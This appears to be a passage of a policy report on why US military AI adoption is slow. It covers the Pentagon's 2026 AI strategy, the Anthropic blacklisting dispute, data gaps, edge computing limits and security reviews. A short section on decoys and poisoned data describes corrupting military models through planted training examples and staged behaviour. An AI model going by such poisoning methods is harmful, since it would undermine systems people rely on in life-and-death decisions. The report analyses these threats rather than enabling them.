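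- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, for planning and managing battles.
- Ender's Foundry improves simulations.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant deals with deterrence.
- GenAI.mil is meant to bring commercial models to all three million staff, at every level of secrecy.
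- Enterprise Agents brings agents into office work.

Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly to the deputy secretary. The projects don't have to wait for a new appropriation, because the strategy draws on money Congress provided in a 2025 budget law and on a reserve inside the department. Under the strategy, programme managers must also build systems from replaceable parts that outside companies can connect to. This is probably its most useful instruction for the Pacific officer, because a tool built that way could change models without a new programme.

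The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. Hegseth has called the group behind this effort a "barrier removal SWAT team", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board can shorten reviews that the Pentagon created itself, but it can't waive the need for an appropriation or the ban on new starts.

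Kane and Chaudhry add that a waiver doesn't fix a staff shortage. For example, the department has too few contracting officers who know how to buy AI by usage instead of at a fixed price. Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, but he and Kane say many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal.

Each of the seven projects was supposed to hold a first demonstration, run by its intended users, within six months, by 9 July 2026. In mid-August Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. No public account of the demonstrations seems to have appeared since. Parts of the strategy are classified, so the Pentagon may have held some of the demonstrations in secret.

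There are partial signs of progress, but they don't amount to seven working demonstrations. GenAI.mil works, but it was already running in December 2025, before the strategy came out. In July 2026 its staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, according to a photo caption published by Vincent. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool of the kind that Agent Network is meant to produce, though it is unclear whether the tool came from that project.

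Meanwhile the Pentagon has moved on to new plans. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the start of October, and its organisers received near-term deadlines two months later, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

A signed contract doesn't guarantee supply. The January strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Those terms ruled out the limits Anthropic wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the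 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The war with Iran began the next day. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The government wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while it told other contractors that the company was a danger. It had no replacement ready. According to Vincent, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told reporters that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake because any supplier might fall behind.

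Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had made the designation under two laws. It won in California in August. Judge Rita Lin described the government's record of its reasons as "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). But the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). The designation remains in force under the second law.

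Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a serious argument for the government's side. He says that a company can't make itself part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight. Anthropic's supporters reply that a company may choose what it sells, and that a government unhappy with the terms can buy from somebody else. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" in court in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and later dissented from the September ruling.

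At the same hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today". A contract for AI therefore has to set terms for models that don't exist yet, and the buyer and seller may disagree each time a new model can do something the old one couldn't.

Maven switched to other models within months, and on 1 May the department raised the number of companies approved to provide frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight. The interruption caused only a fairly short delay because other American companies had models nearly as good. A country can lead the world in AI while its armed forces can't use its best model, and the interruption would have been far more serious if one company had been well ahead of the rest, as many forecasts of a decisive advantage assume.

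### The case for slow procedure

The US Constitution lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law, so some delay is unavoidable if elected representatives are to decide. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told Steckler that members of a House committee demanded a line-by-line account of his request, and that he left feeling he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". Shanahan wanted room to experiment, but he was asking for public money for a new organisation with few results to show, and the committee had good reason to ask what the money would buy.

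Many of the rules also began as responses to expensive failures. Steckler, who wants the military to adopt AI faster, still argues against dropping steps such as studying a system's technical data before buying it. A large budget and a short deadline push officials to buy whatever is available, even if it is immature or overpriced. He thinks this may have contributed to Replicator's choice of the Switchblade. The people who would catch such mistakes are already scarce. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the proper use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

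Congress also uses its control of spending less admirably, to protect old programmes. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on one better able to survive jamming, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked it. Members of both parties lobbied for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled class of small warship, because thousands of jobs depended on it. New AI programmes have to compete for money with old ones that voters support.

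The good arguments for slow procedure also justify only part of the delay. They support examining a tool carefully before the military buys it in quantity, and having Congress vote on whether to pay for it. But most of the Pacific officer's 22 to 30 months would be spent waiting for the next date in the budget calendar, with hardly anyone examining the tool.

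## Getting data that AI can use

Once the Pacific officer has a contract, the ship-matching tool needs data for three purposes. Its developers train it on past sightings that people have already matched to the right ships. In use, it needs a live feed from radars, satellites and aircraft. Afterwards, somebody has to record whether each match was correct so that users can tell how far to trust later ones. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists bad or insufficient data among the common reasons why AI projects fail. Sometimes developers have good data in the laboratory, but the units using the model can't get the same data in the field.

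### From the sensor to the database

Much military data is lost soon after a sensor produces it. In 2024 Lieutenant Artem Sherbinin, chief technology officer of the US Navy's AI task force for surface ships, said that each warship produces about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. At that rate the whole fleet would produce about 40 petabytes a day. Inside Defense (2024) reported that the Navy was keeping "miniscule percentages" of its data because ships lack storage and the Pentagon is reluctant to pay for more. Nobody needs all of the data, most of which presumably records empty sea, but the crew has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which hours will matter.

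Combat sped up the Navy's work on getting sensor data off its ships. When Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles at ships in the Red Sea in October 2023, this took weeks or months. Eight months later, the Navy was aiming for 24 hours. In March 2026, a company delivered the first kit that continuously collects data on board and prepares it for AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026). The Navy has more than 250 ships, so this is a small start.

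Stored data also needs labels. Colonel Chris Anderson, who managed the US Army's intelligence software, said in 2024 that the service's data was "spread out all over the place" and "not labeled", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Plug and play’*. For the ship-matching tool, an analyst would have to label old radar tracks and photographs with the vessel each one shows. Routine records can also be unreliable. *The Honesty Premium*, a newsletter, cites an Army journal article that found that more than 82% of the entries in one dataset were useless and that about 62% of bulldozers had impossible readings. Those figures are second-hand, but a model that predicts breakdowns from such records would be worthless.

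Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers don't secure the rights to do so. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the office that checks federal spending for Congress, reports that some contractors also use proprietary interfaces, which restrict the government's ability to connect other software to the data. The Pacific officer can ask for data rights and open interfaces while companies are still competing for the contract. After the signing, the winner has little reason to give them away. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to count the new contracts that include data rights. Publishing that count would also give outsiders a simple measure of progress.

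Secrecy is another obstacle. Satellite sightings may sit on a more secret network than reports from patrol aircraft, and the tool needs both. The services can decide how secret their data is, but that doesn't give them authority to move it between levels. Officials told GAO that these transfers cause some of the longest delays in sharing data. Once someone has marked a file as closed to foreigners, the marking is hard to change even if it was a mistake. Some of this caution is justified because a ship's reported position can reveal which sensor found it.

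Databases also go out of date. The American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 seems to have resulted from outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. Records of results can be missing altogether. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. The war therefore produced a great deal of data but apparently no verified results for checking the next version of the software.

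Some projects have done all this work well. In 2007 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, deployed a system in Iraq to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepts with satellite images, information from raids and reports of enemy movements. Grossman and Goldman report that processing the data in Iraq cut the time to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or minutes. Like the fast programmes of the Second World War, the system had a narrow purpose and was built to meet an urgent threat.

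### Connecting sensors and shooters

The Pentagon's broadest attempt to join up its data is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. It aims to let a Navy radar, for example, find a missile launcher and send the launcher's position directly to an Air Force aircraft or an Army battery. At present, analysts in many operations centres read data from several screens and type it into another system, a method known as "swivel chair" analysis. CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide many separate programmes. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019 and asked for more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal 2025.

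In February 2024 Hicks, who had launched Replicator, said that a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 existed (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). But fourteen months later, GAO's auditors found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure its progress, and that the services were building their own systems largely in isolation. Full control of a contested battlefield would require links between hundreds of critical systems. The officials the auditors interviewed knew of nobody working to fix excessive secrecy, and CJADC2's leaders said the problem was outside their authority.

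GAO recommended creating a framework, sharing lessons from experiments, and dealing with the main obstacles. In February 2026 it still listed all three recommendations as open. In July 2025, six years into the project, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) recommended a policy on how to tag and label data on the network shared with allies.

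Hicks and the auditors could both be right, because the successes are local. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told GAO that new data links let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. In another experiment, engineers joined a planning system to a logistics system so that planners could see at once whether supplies would support an operation. Planners had previously combined the information by hand in documents and slides. But GAO found that the teams behind such experiments seldom shared what they had learned, so other units risked solving the same problems again.

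The Army has gone furthest within a single service. Its new command system, NGC2, brings together more than 40 applications and is a potentially attractive target for hackers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Two divisions experimented with the system for more than a year. In September, the Texas-based III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under the Army's wider rollout (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The Army hopes to link two divisions by the end of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). If it succeeds, it will still have to connect NGC2 to the Navy's and Air Force's systems.

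### Why data about war is scarce

Better databases can't provide data from a war that hasn't happened. An executive at the company that makes the Navy's collection kit compared the kit to the system behind driverless cars, whose makers gather driving data, train on it and keep collecting more. Waymo, Google's sister company, has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Steckler argues that no comparable data exists for autonomous weapons sent to unfamiliar places.

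The main difference between military and civilian data is now how closely it matches the conditions the AI will face, rather than its volume. In June, a military dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, according to Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*. But an armed force usually has to learn from one war and fight in another, whereas Waymo can send a car back to the same junction the next day, among drivers who aren't trying to fool it. For some kinds of combat there is no recent data, since no two navies have fought a battle between aircraft carriers since 1944. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, point out that American and Israeli combat data comes largely from overhead surveillance and operations against much weaker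 opponents.

A long war can end the data shortage for the countries fighting it. Ukraine probably had little battlefield footage before 2022, but Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* describes a system that later held two million hours of video and grew by more than six terabytes a day. One American warship produces about 25 times as much raw data, but volume means little without labels. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, a government platform for training AI, has more than five million labelled frames. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that AI trained on this data helps identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In October, Russia's defence ministry also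 announced a platform for training military AI on combat data and said that more than 40 organisations had joined, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026).

Such data loses value as the fighting changes. Recordings of drones that lost their radio link to jamming are little help with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which have become common in Ukraine. The footage is also a biased sample, because it leaves out vehicles that hid from drones successfully. Developers can't always fix such gaps by adding more of the missing cases. Steckler cites researchers who trained driverless cars on crash data, which made the cars swerve so violently that they caused more crashes.

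Ukrainian footage would help the Pacific officer even less, since it shows mostly tanks, guns, infantry and drones, and the tool has to recognise Chinese ships. China is also short of relevant combat data because it last fought a major war in 1979, so the shortage limits what AI can do for both sides without clearly favouring either.

### Decoys and poisoned data

An opponent can also make the data wrong on purpose. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian troops use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers in what it calls "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and attacking the places that store it.

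Decoys fool a trained model, but someone can also poison a model earlier by planting false examples in its training data, so that it learns the wrong patterns. Jennifer Swanson, then a senior Army official for data and software, said that any commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today", according to Breaking Defense. That is an exaggeration if she meant deliberate sabotage, since much of what is wrong on the internet is ordinary error. But she was more worried about the models that inform decisions in battle, which an enemy has a much stronger motive to corrupt.

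Staging may be the hardest trick to detect. A navy that knows satellites are watching could use one pattern of movement and radio traffic in every exercise and keep another for war. A model trained on years of this data would then learn the wrong pattern. Staging also fooled people in 1944, when the Allies used dummy equipment and fake radio messages to convince German intelligence that they would land at Calais. Combining several kinds of sensor helps, because a plywood tank then also needs a heat source and believable tracks. This makes deception more expensive, but a rich opponent can still afford it.

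### What better models would fix

Frontier models weaken part of the case that data problems will hold armed forces back. Developers first train these models on a very large general dataset, then fine-tune them for a particular job. Grossman and Goldman note that fine-tuning takes much less computing power than the initial training, and that better data can make up for having less data. A model that has already learned from millions of pictures of ships may need far fewer labelled examples than the tens of thousands per type of object that CSIS estimated.

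Models can also do much of the tedious work on old databases. They can suggest labels for an analyst to check, recognize when two records with different names describe the same ship, and write the code that connects one system to another. The models of late 2026 are good at these ordinary office and programming tasks.

The Army's recent experience suggests that format problems can be fixed quickly once leaders insist on access to the systems. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll saw a Ukrainian command system in Germany and realised that American ones were "just not as integrated", according to the Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas*. The U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* describes how the Army then brought soldiers, engineers and companies together to open up its existing systems so that they could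 share data. By June some of the results were reaching troops abroad.

No model can recover sensor data that a ship never saved. A model could warn a targeting officer that an entry is ten years old or conflicts with a newer photograph, which would be very useful. If there is no newer photograph, somebody still has to send a satellite or an aircraft to look. A better model also doesn't change which files its user is allowed to see. GAO found that intelligence agencies often don't provide their data to the wider Pentagon. Contractors may own the rest. Governments could remove many of these restrictions quickly in an emergency, so they are a delay that depends on political will. The lack of data about a future enemy is closer to a cap, at least until the fighting starts.

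Developers hope to get round that cap with synthetic, or computer-generated, data. Steckler and Winter-Levy say it can't reliably replace real combat data yet but is improving rapidly. It should work best where the physics is well known, as with a destroyer's appearance in fog or its radar echo from an unusual angle. An enemy commander's choices are much harder to simulate, because nobody can check the simulation against real behavior before a war.

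Grossman and Goldman explain that language models became so good at programming, by contrast, because the internet is full of code and a computer can easily check whether an answer works. Hacking has much the same advantages, since an attacker can often practise on a copy of the target's software and see at once whether the attack succeeds. The shortage of combat data is therefore a much weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's hacking scenario than to his drone swarms.

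## Running AI at the front

Once developers have trained the ship-matching tool, the Pacific officer has to decide where to run it. Training a model takes a data centre, but running a trained one takes far less computing, as CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* explains. The tool could run in a distant data centre or on the ship or aircraft that carries the sensor. A data centre can run the strongest models, but forces at the front can reach it only through a radio or satellite link, which an enemy can jam. An onboard computer works without the link but has to fit within the vehicle's limits on power, weight and space. A small server at a nearby headquarters is a compromise between the two.

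### What a small computer can run

Memory is the easiest limit to calculate. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so the memory it needs is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes that store each one. At the usual two bytes each, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can cut this to 4 GB by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, a technique called quantisation.

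Memory also limits speed. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read roughly the whole model from memory. The maximum number of tokens per second is therefore about the memory bandwidth (how many gigabytes the processor can read each second) divided by the size of the model in gigabytes.

The table applies both calculations to three boards that NVIDIA sells for robots and other small machines. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes 4 GB and the larger one 35 GB.

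| Board | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Top speed, 8 billion parameters | Top speed, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | 26 tokens/s | Doesn't fit |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | 51 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 68 tokens/s | 8 tokens/s |

Even on Thor, the larger model would need at least 25 seconds to write a 200-token report. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take 500 GB, almost all the memory of four Thor boards. Many of these models run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token, but they still need memory for all of them.

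The speeds in the table are also upper limits. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) measured about 25 tokens a second in *Seeing at the Edge*, running a 2-billion-parameter model that can read images on an Orin Nano, compared with the roughly 100 that the formula would allow.

Computing also shortens a drone's flight. Endurance is the energy in the battery divided by the power the drone uses for flight and computing together. A small quadcopter with a 100-watt-hour battery that needs 200 watts to fly can stay up for 30 minutes. Adding 50 watts of computing cuts this to 24 minutes, and a Thor board at its full 130 watts cuts it to 18. The 13.5 watts that Liao and colleagues measured on the Orin Nano would shorten the flight by only about two minutes. These figures leave out the weight of the board and its cooling, which would raise the power needed for flight.

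Computing uses a larger share of the battery on machines that need little power to move. A small fixed-wing drone that cruises on 50 watts would lose half its flying time to a 50-watt computer. A hidden camera that uses 1 watt could watch a road for 100 hours on the quadcopter's battery, but for less than seven if it also ran an Orin Nano continuously at 13.5 watts. This may explain why, according to *The Power Trap* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), drones that used to loiter for hours ran down quickly in recent Pacific exercises once jamming forced them to do their own processing. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

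Computers at the front also have to get rid of heat. In tests by Liao and colleagues, a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, overheated after 14 to 17 minutes of continuous work, although it had a fan and the room was at 20°C. It then slowed by about 24%. The same computer with a separate AI chip stayed cool, ran almost three times as fast and used less power. The right chip can solve the heat problem for a small model, but Washington Technology's *The edge is where military AI meets reality* (2026), an opinion article, warns that more powerful processors often need more power and cooling than tactical vehicles can supply.

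### How much a model loses when it shrinks

Rounding a model's parameters to 4 bits does little harm in most tests. In *EdgeVLN*, Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) used this method to shrink an 8-billion-parameter model that steers a robot by following written directions from 16.06 GB to 7.94 GB. It didn't shrink to 4 GB because they left some parameters at full precision. The robot reached its goal and stopped there on 57.3% of 1,839 simulated routes through buildings, down from 57.7% before compression. At 2 bits, the success rate fell to 46%.

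Compression also made the model usable on a robot. The original didn't fit in the memory of a 16 GB Jetson board, so the board had to keep reloading parts of it from storage, and each step took 14 seconds. The compressed version took 0.67 seconds per step and drew about 17 watts. Another 4-bit version of nearly the same size took 21 seconds because it ran on different software, so a model that fits on a board may still run slowly.

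Results for robot arms were less encouraging. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran more than 180,000 simulated trials with four models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The compressed versions that they could run at true low precision needed a third to a half of the originals' memory, and most did about as well on the standard tasks. The researchers then changed the camera angle, lighting, background and other conditions. Some versions that had seemed unharmed succeeded 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points less often than the originals on the same altered tasks. These losses are small, but they appeared when conditions became unfamiliar, as they usually are in war.

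Bukhari and colleagues also found that compression often made the models slower. On the Thor board, every 4-bit version was slower than its original, by up to 1.9 times. Compression speeds up a model when the processor spends most of its time reading from memory, as it does when writing text. In one of the robot models, arithmetic limited the speed of the compressed part, so using smaller numbers didn't help.

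Much larger losses come from replacing a big model with a small one. Steckler reports that the best object detectors for small devices do roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and that models capable of reasoning take far too long on a drone. The 2-billion-parameter model that Liao and colleagues tested answered only 60% to 64% of 25 questions about pictures correctly, and took an average of 6 to 23 seconds per answer, depending on the hardware. Even in the shorter time, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers about 110 metres. The model was far too slow to steer with, though it dates from 2024 and newer models of its size are better. Drones that recognise targets in flight use much smaller, specialised networks that detect objects without generating text.

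### Sending the data to a bigger computer

Instead of carrying a small computer, a drone can send its video elsewhere for processing. A compressed high-definition feed takes around 5 megabits per second, so a satellite link that can upload 100 megabits per second carries 20 feeds. Forty drones would need two such links. If jamming cut one link to 10 megabits per second, that link would carry two feeds.

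Processing on the drone nearly removes this bottleneck. Suppose each of the forty drones runs a small detector and sends a 1,000-byte report every second, giving the type and position of what it has found. Together, the reports need about a third of a megabit per second. Headquarters could then ask for a few pictures to check. The drawback is that the stronger model never receives images of ships that the small detector missed.

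A server near the front avoids some of these problems, because drones can reach it over shorter radio links that are harder to jam. According to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* (2025), one Thor board can decode up to 92 high-definition video streams at once. Analysing them all would take more computing, but sending them over a satellite would take about 460 megabits per second. iHLS, an Israeli defence-technology site, describes rugged portable servers built by the contractor GDIT with Google's technology. The servers run AI models without a connection, are certified for classified work and have been used in a US Air Force exercise.

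A large model can also fit in a headquarters. A standard data-centre server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, and draws about 10 kilowatts. A trailer-mounted generator can supply that, but the headquarters then needs more fuel and cooling and becomes easier to find. CSIS notes that large command posts already stand out because of their antennas, generators and vehicles, and that Ukraine repeatedly struck Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka, an airfield near Kherson.

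Data centres behind the front are targets too. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. But Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reported that the disruption seemed local and limited, because Amazon can move work to other sites. The American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude and didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The strikes are therefore good evidence that an enemy will attack data centres within its reach, but not that such attacks weaken a force whose data centres are spread across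 several continents.

### What jamming stops

A jammer transmits noise on a radio link's frequencies so that the receiver can't pick out the signal. Satellite navigation is especially easy to jam because its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. An enemy can also send false navigation signals that make a drone miscalculate its position. Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's communications. Daniels (2026) argues in *AI and autonomy in contested operations* that American forces should presume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. Latent AI, one of the companies that supported the study, sells software for running models on small devices, but the war in Ukraine supports the same advice.

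Without a communications link, a drone can still recognise objects, follow a target and fly a route loaded before take-off. A radar can also identify an approaching drone and warn nearby soldiers. CSIS reports that some drones in Ukraine carry software that lets several of them coordinate their routes and attacks without a distant server, though they must still exchange signals with one another. Cameras can partly replace satellite navigation, but Steckler warns that they work badly in poor visibility or when the landscape changes quickly, and that the better methods use more sensors, which add weight and consume more power.

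When the connection is lost, tools that depend on a language model in a data centre stop working, and so does anything that needs fresh information from elsewhere. If the Pacific officer installs the ship-matching tool on a destroyer and jamming cuts the satellite link, the tool can still study the destroyer's own radar tracks, but it won't receive new satellite sightings to match with them. A stronger onboard model can make better guesses from old information but can't replace the missing sightings. Commanders also can't correct the system or call it back, which makes soldiers' trust in it more important.

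Jamming is rarely total, and armed forces can get around it by changing frequencies rapidly, pointing narrow beams at satellites, or attacking the jammer, whose own signal reveals its position. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. In principle, a powerful computer beside the pilot could run the drone's AI over the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and the drone has to carry the reel.

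Another approach is to keep local devices connected to each other when the wider network fails. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) reports that the US Marines are evaluating software from the company Ditto that connects nearby radios, phones and drones directly, without a central server. Ditto says it has experimented with American special forces and Nordic militaries. Defense One could find little detail on whether earlier Marine trials had cut access to the cloud. In 2024 the colonel then leading the project said that CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to join up its data, couldn't succeed without the cloud. If that is still true, jamming threatens the whole effort, not just individual drones.

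### Ships, headquarters and cheap drones

Ships have the least trouble with power. A destroyer's generators produce several megawatts, so a 10-kilowatt server is a minor load, and large ships already have rooms full of computers. Their main problem is unreliable connectivity. Rear Admiral Stephen Donald complained in Breaking Defense's *Navy, Marines race for better at-sea connectivity using clouds* (2023) that "I don't have access to the cloud all the time while I'm afloat". A ship with its own server and a good open-weight model could do much of the work without a connection. Large aircraft also have generators and can carry strong models, though space and cooling are tighter. A fixed headquarters can also run strong models, but a mobile one has to balance computing against the need to move and hide.

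Running advanced AI is much harder on cheap drones. Thor's developer kit cost $3,499 at launch, more than three times the price of most of Ukraine's expendable drones. Cheaper boards can run a detector that recognises vehicles, but not a model that can reason about an unfamiliar situation. Small Wars Journal points out that American plans depend increasingly on large numbers of these small craft, which have the least power and the least reliable links. It adds that China has put more effort into low-power chips and systems that need less bandwidth. If so, China might lose less of its AI capability than the United States when each side jams the other, even if China's best models were weaker.

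Contracts can also keep a strong model off the battlefield. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a "cloud-only deployment" and rules out putting the company's models on edge devices, where the military might use them in autonomous weapons. That would keep them off the Pacific officer's patrol aircraft even if the hardware could run them. The restriction doesn't apply to other suppliers or to open-weight models, which anyone can install. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) reported that the Pentagon was looking for smaller models that could run on local computers, perhaps even a laptop.

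### How fast the limits are moving

Small computers are improving quickly by some measures. Thor went on general sale in August 2025, about three and a half years after the AGX Orin. NVIDIA says it offers up to 7.5 times as much computing power and 3.5 times the energy efficiency, but the company is comparing 4-bit arithmetic on the new board with 8-bit arithmetic on the old one. Like for like, the gains are probably about half as large, which would mean that efficiency doubled roughly every four years, rather than the two years implied by NVIDIA's figures.

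Memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a board can generate text, rose by only a third between the same two boards. If it kept growing at that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than 25 years. Two products are too few to establish a reliable trend, and a different memory design could change the rate. Still, most of the improvement in the next few years will probably have to come from better small models and better software.

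Both are becoming available. NVIDIA has released a 4-billion-parameter model for robots that developers can adapt to a particular machine in about a day. It also reports that its software tools let some robot makers cut memory use by up to 15 GB and move to a board with half the memory. In early 2027 the company plans to sell a module with the same memory bandwidth as Thor at about half the size and power, but only 32 GB of memory. These are a supplier's claims about its own products, but they are consistent with the independent finding that halving a model's size barely reduces its skill.

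Limited computing at the front therefore delays the use of any given AI capability there but doesn't prevent it. A task that needs a headquarters server today will fit on a large drone in a few years and on a cheap one some time later. The gap between the front and the data centre will last longer, because data centres will improve too, and a machine with a thousand times the computing power will always be able to run a stronger model than a small drone can. This gap limits what a small drone can do alone, but only on tasks that need the best AI of the time. Following a tank doesn't require the best AI, and although working out an enemy commander's plan might, a headquarters can do that work and send the answer to the front in a short message when the link allows.

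The first state with superhuman AI therefore couldn't simply put it into every drone. It could use the AI in its data centres to design better small models for drones, which would pass on some of the advantage, but it would still need factories to build the drones.

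## Testing and authorising the system

Suppose the Pacific officer now has a contract, data and a computer to run the ship-matching tool on. Before sailors can rely on the tool, it has to go through both a security review and testing. Security reviewers judge whether the software would endanger the network, for example by giving hackers a way in, and grant an authority to operate if they accept the risk. Testers check whether the tool matches ships correctly, when it fails, and whether ordinary sailors can work it. A tool can pass one check and fail the other, since a secure program may still mistake a tanker for a destroyer.

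### The security review

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) follows an imaginary drone swarm through the American security review, and the ship-matching tool would take much the same route. The officer first has to find an authorising official, a senior official with the power to accept the risk. No directory lists these officials, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. At least one programme met a backlog of more than a year. The officer and the supplier then choose security measures from a federal catalogue of over 1,000, of which several hundred usually apply. The supplier implements and documents the measures, and an assessor spends a week or two checking the work.

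The file then joins the authorising official's queue. That official may be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. If a document is missing, the file goes back and the wait starts again.

An approval covers particular people using the tool for a particular mission, so a second command that wants it normally needs its own approval. The tool also uses satellite intelligence, so it would probably need a separate approval from the intelligence agencies. The paperwork therefore grows as more commands adopt the tool, which is a serious obstacle to putting AI into a whole force but a much smaller one for a single hacking unit.

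Authorising officials have little reason to hurry, because they are held accountable for security breaches but not for delays. A former intelligence officer quoted by Carroll believed that software problems had caused civilian deaths while critical fixes waited for approval. Still, an enemy who gets into a military network can steal data or disable the network. Carroll rejects a proposal to skip the review before first use, because fines cannot undo a leak of secrets.

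AI makes the review harder. Few assessors know how to judge a model's training data or the way it reaches decisions, and a supplier can't produce some of the usual documents for a neural network.

### How many models go by

A single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They also cite a 2026 survey of 200 Pentagon decision-makers involved in authorisations, none of whom reported a time under six months. Second Front Systems, which sells a platform that promises to speed up authorisations, commissioned the survey and reported it in an advertising article, *Policy says move faster* (2026).

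Better figures don't seem to exist. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no baseline data on how long authorisations take. People also measure from different starting points. A programme manager counts from the contract, while an authorising official counts from when a complete file arrives. In one security firm's records of 20 projects, authorisation took up to 36 months. The range of 12 to 18 months is best read as a rough guide to first approvals.

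The number of new models that appear during a review is the length of the review divided by the time between releases. The table rounds down to whole models.

| Length of review | New model every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
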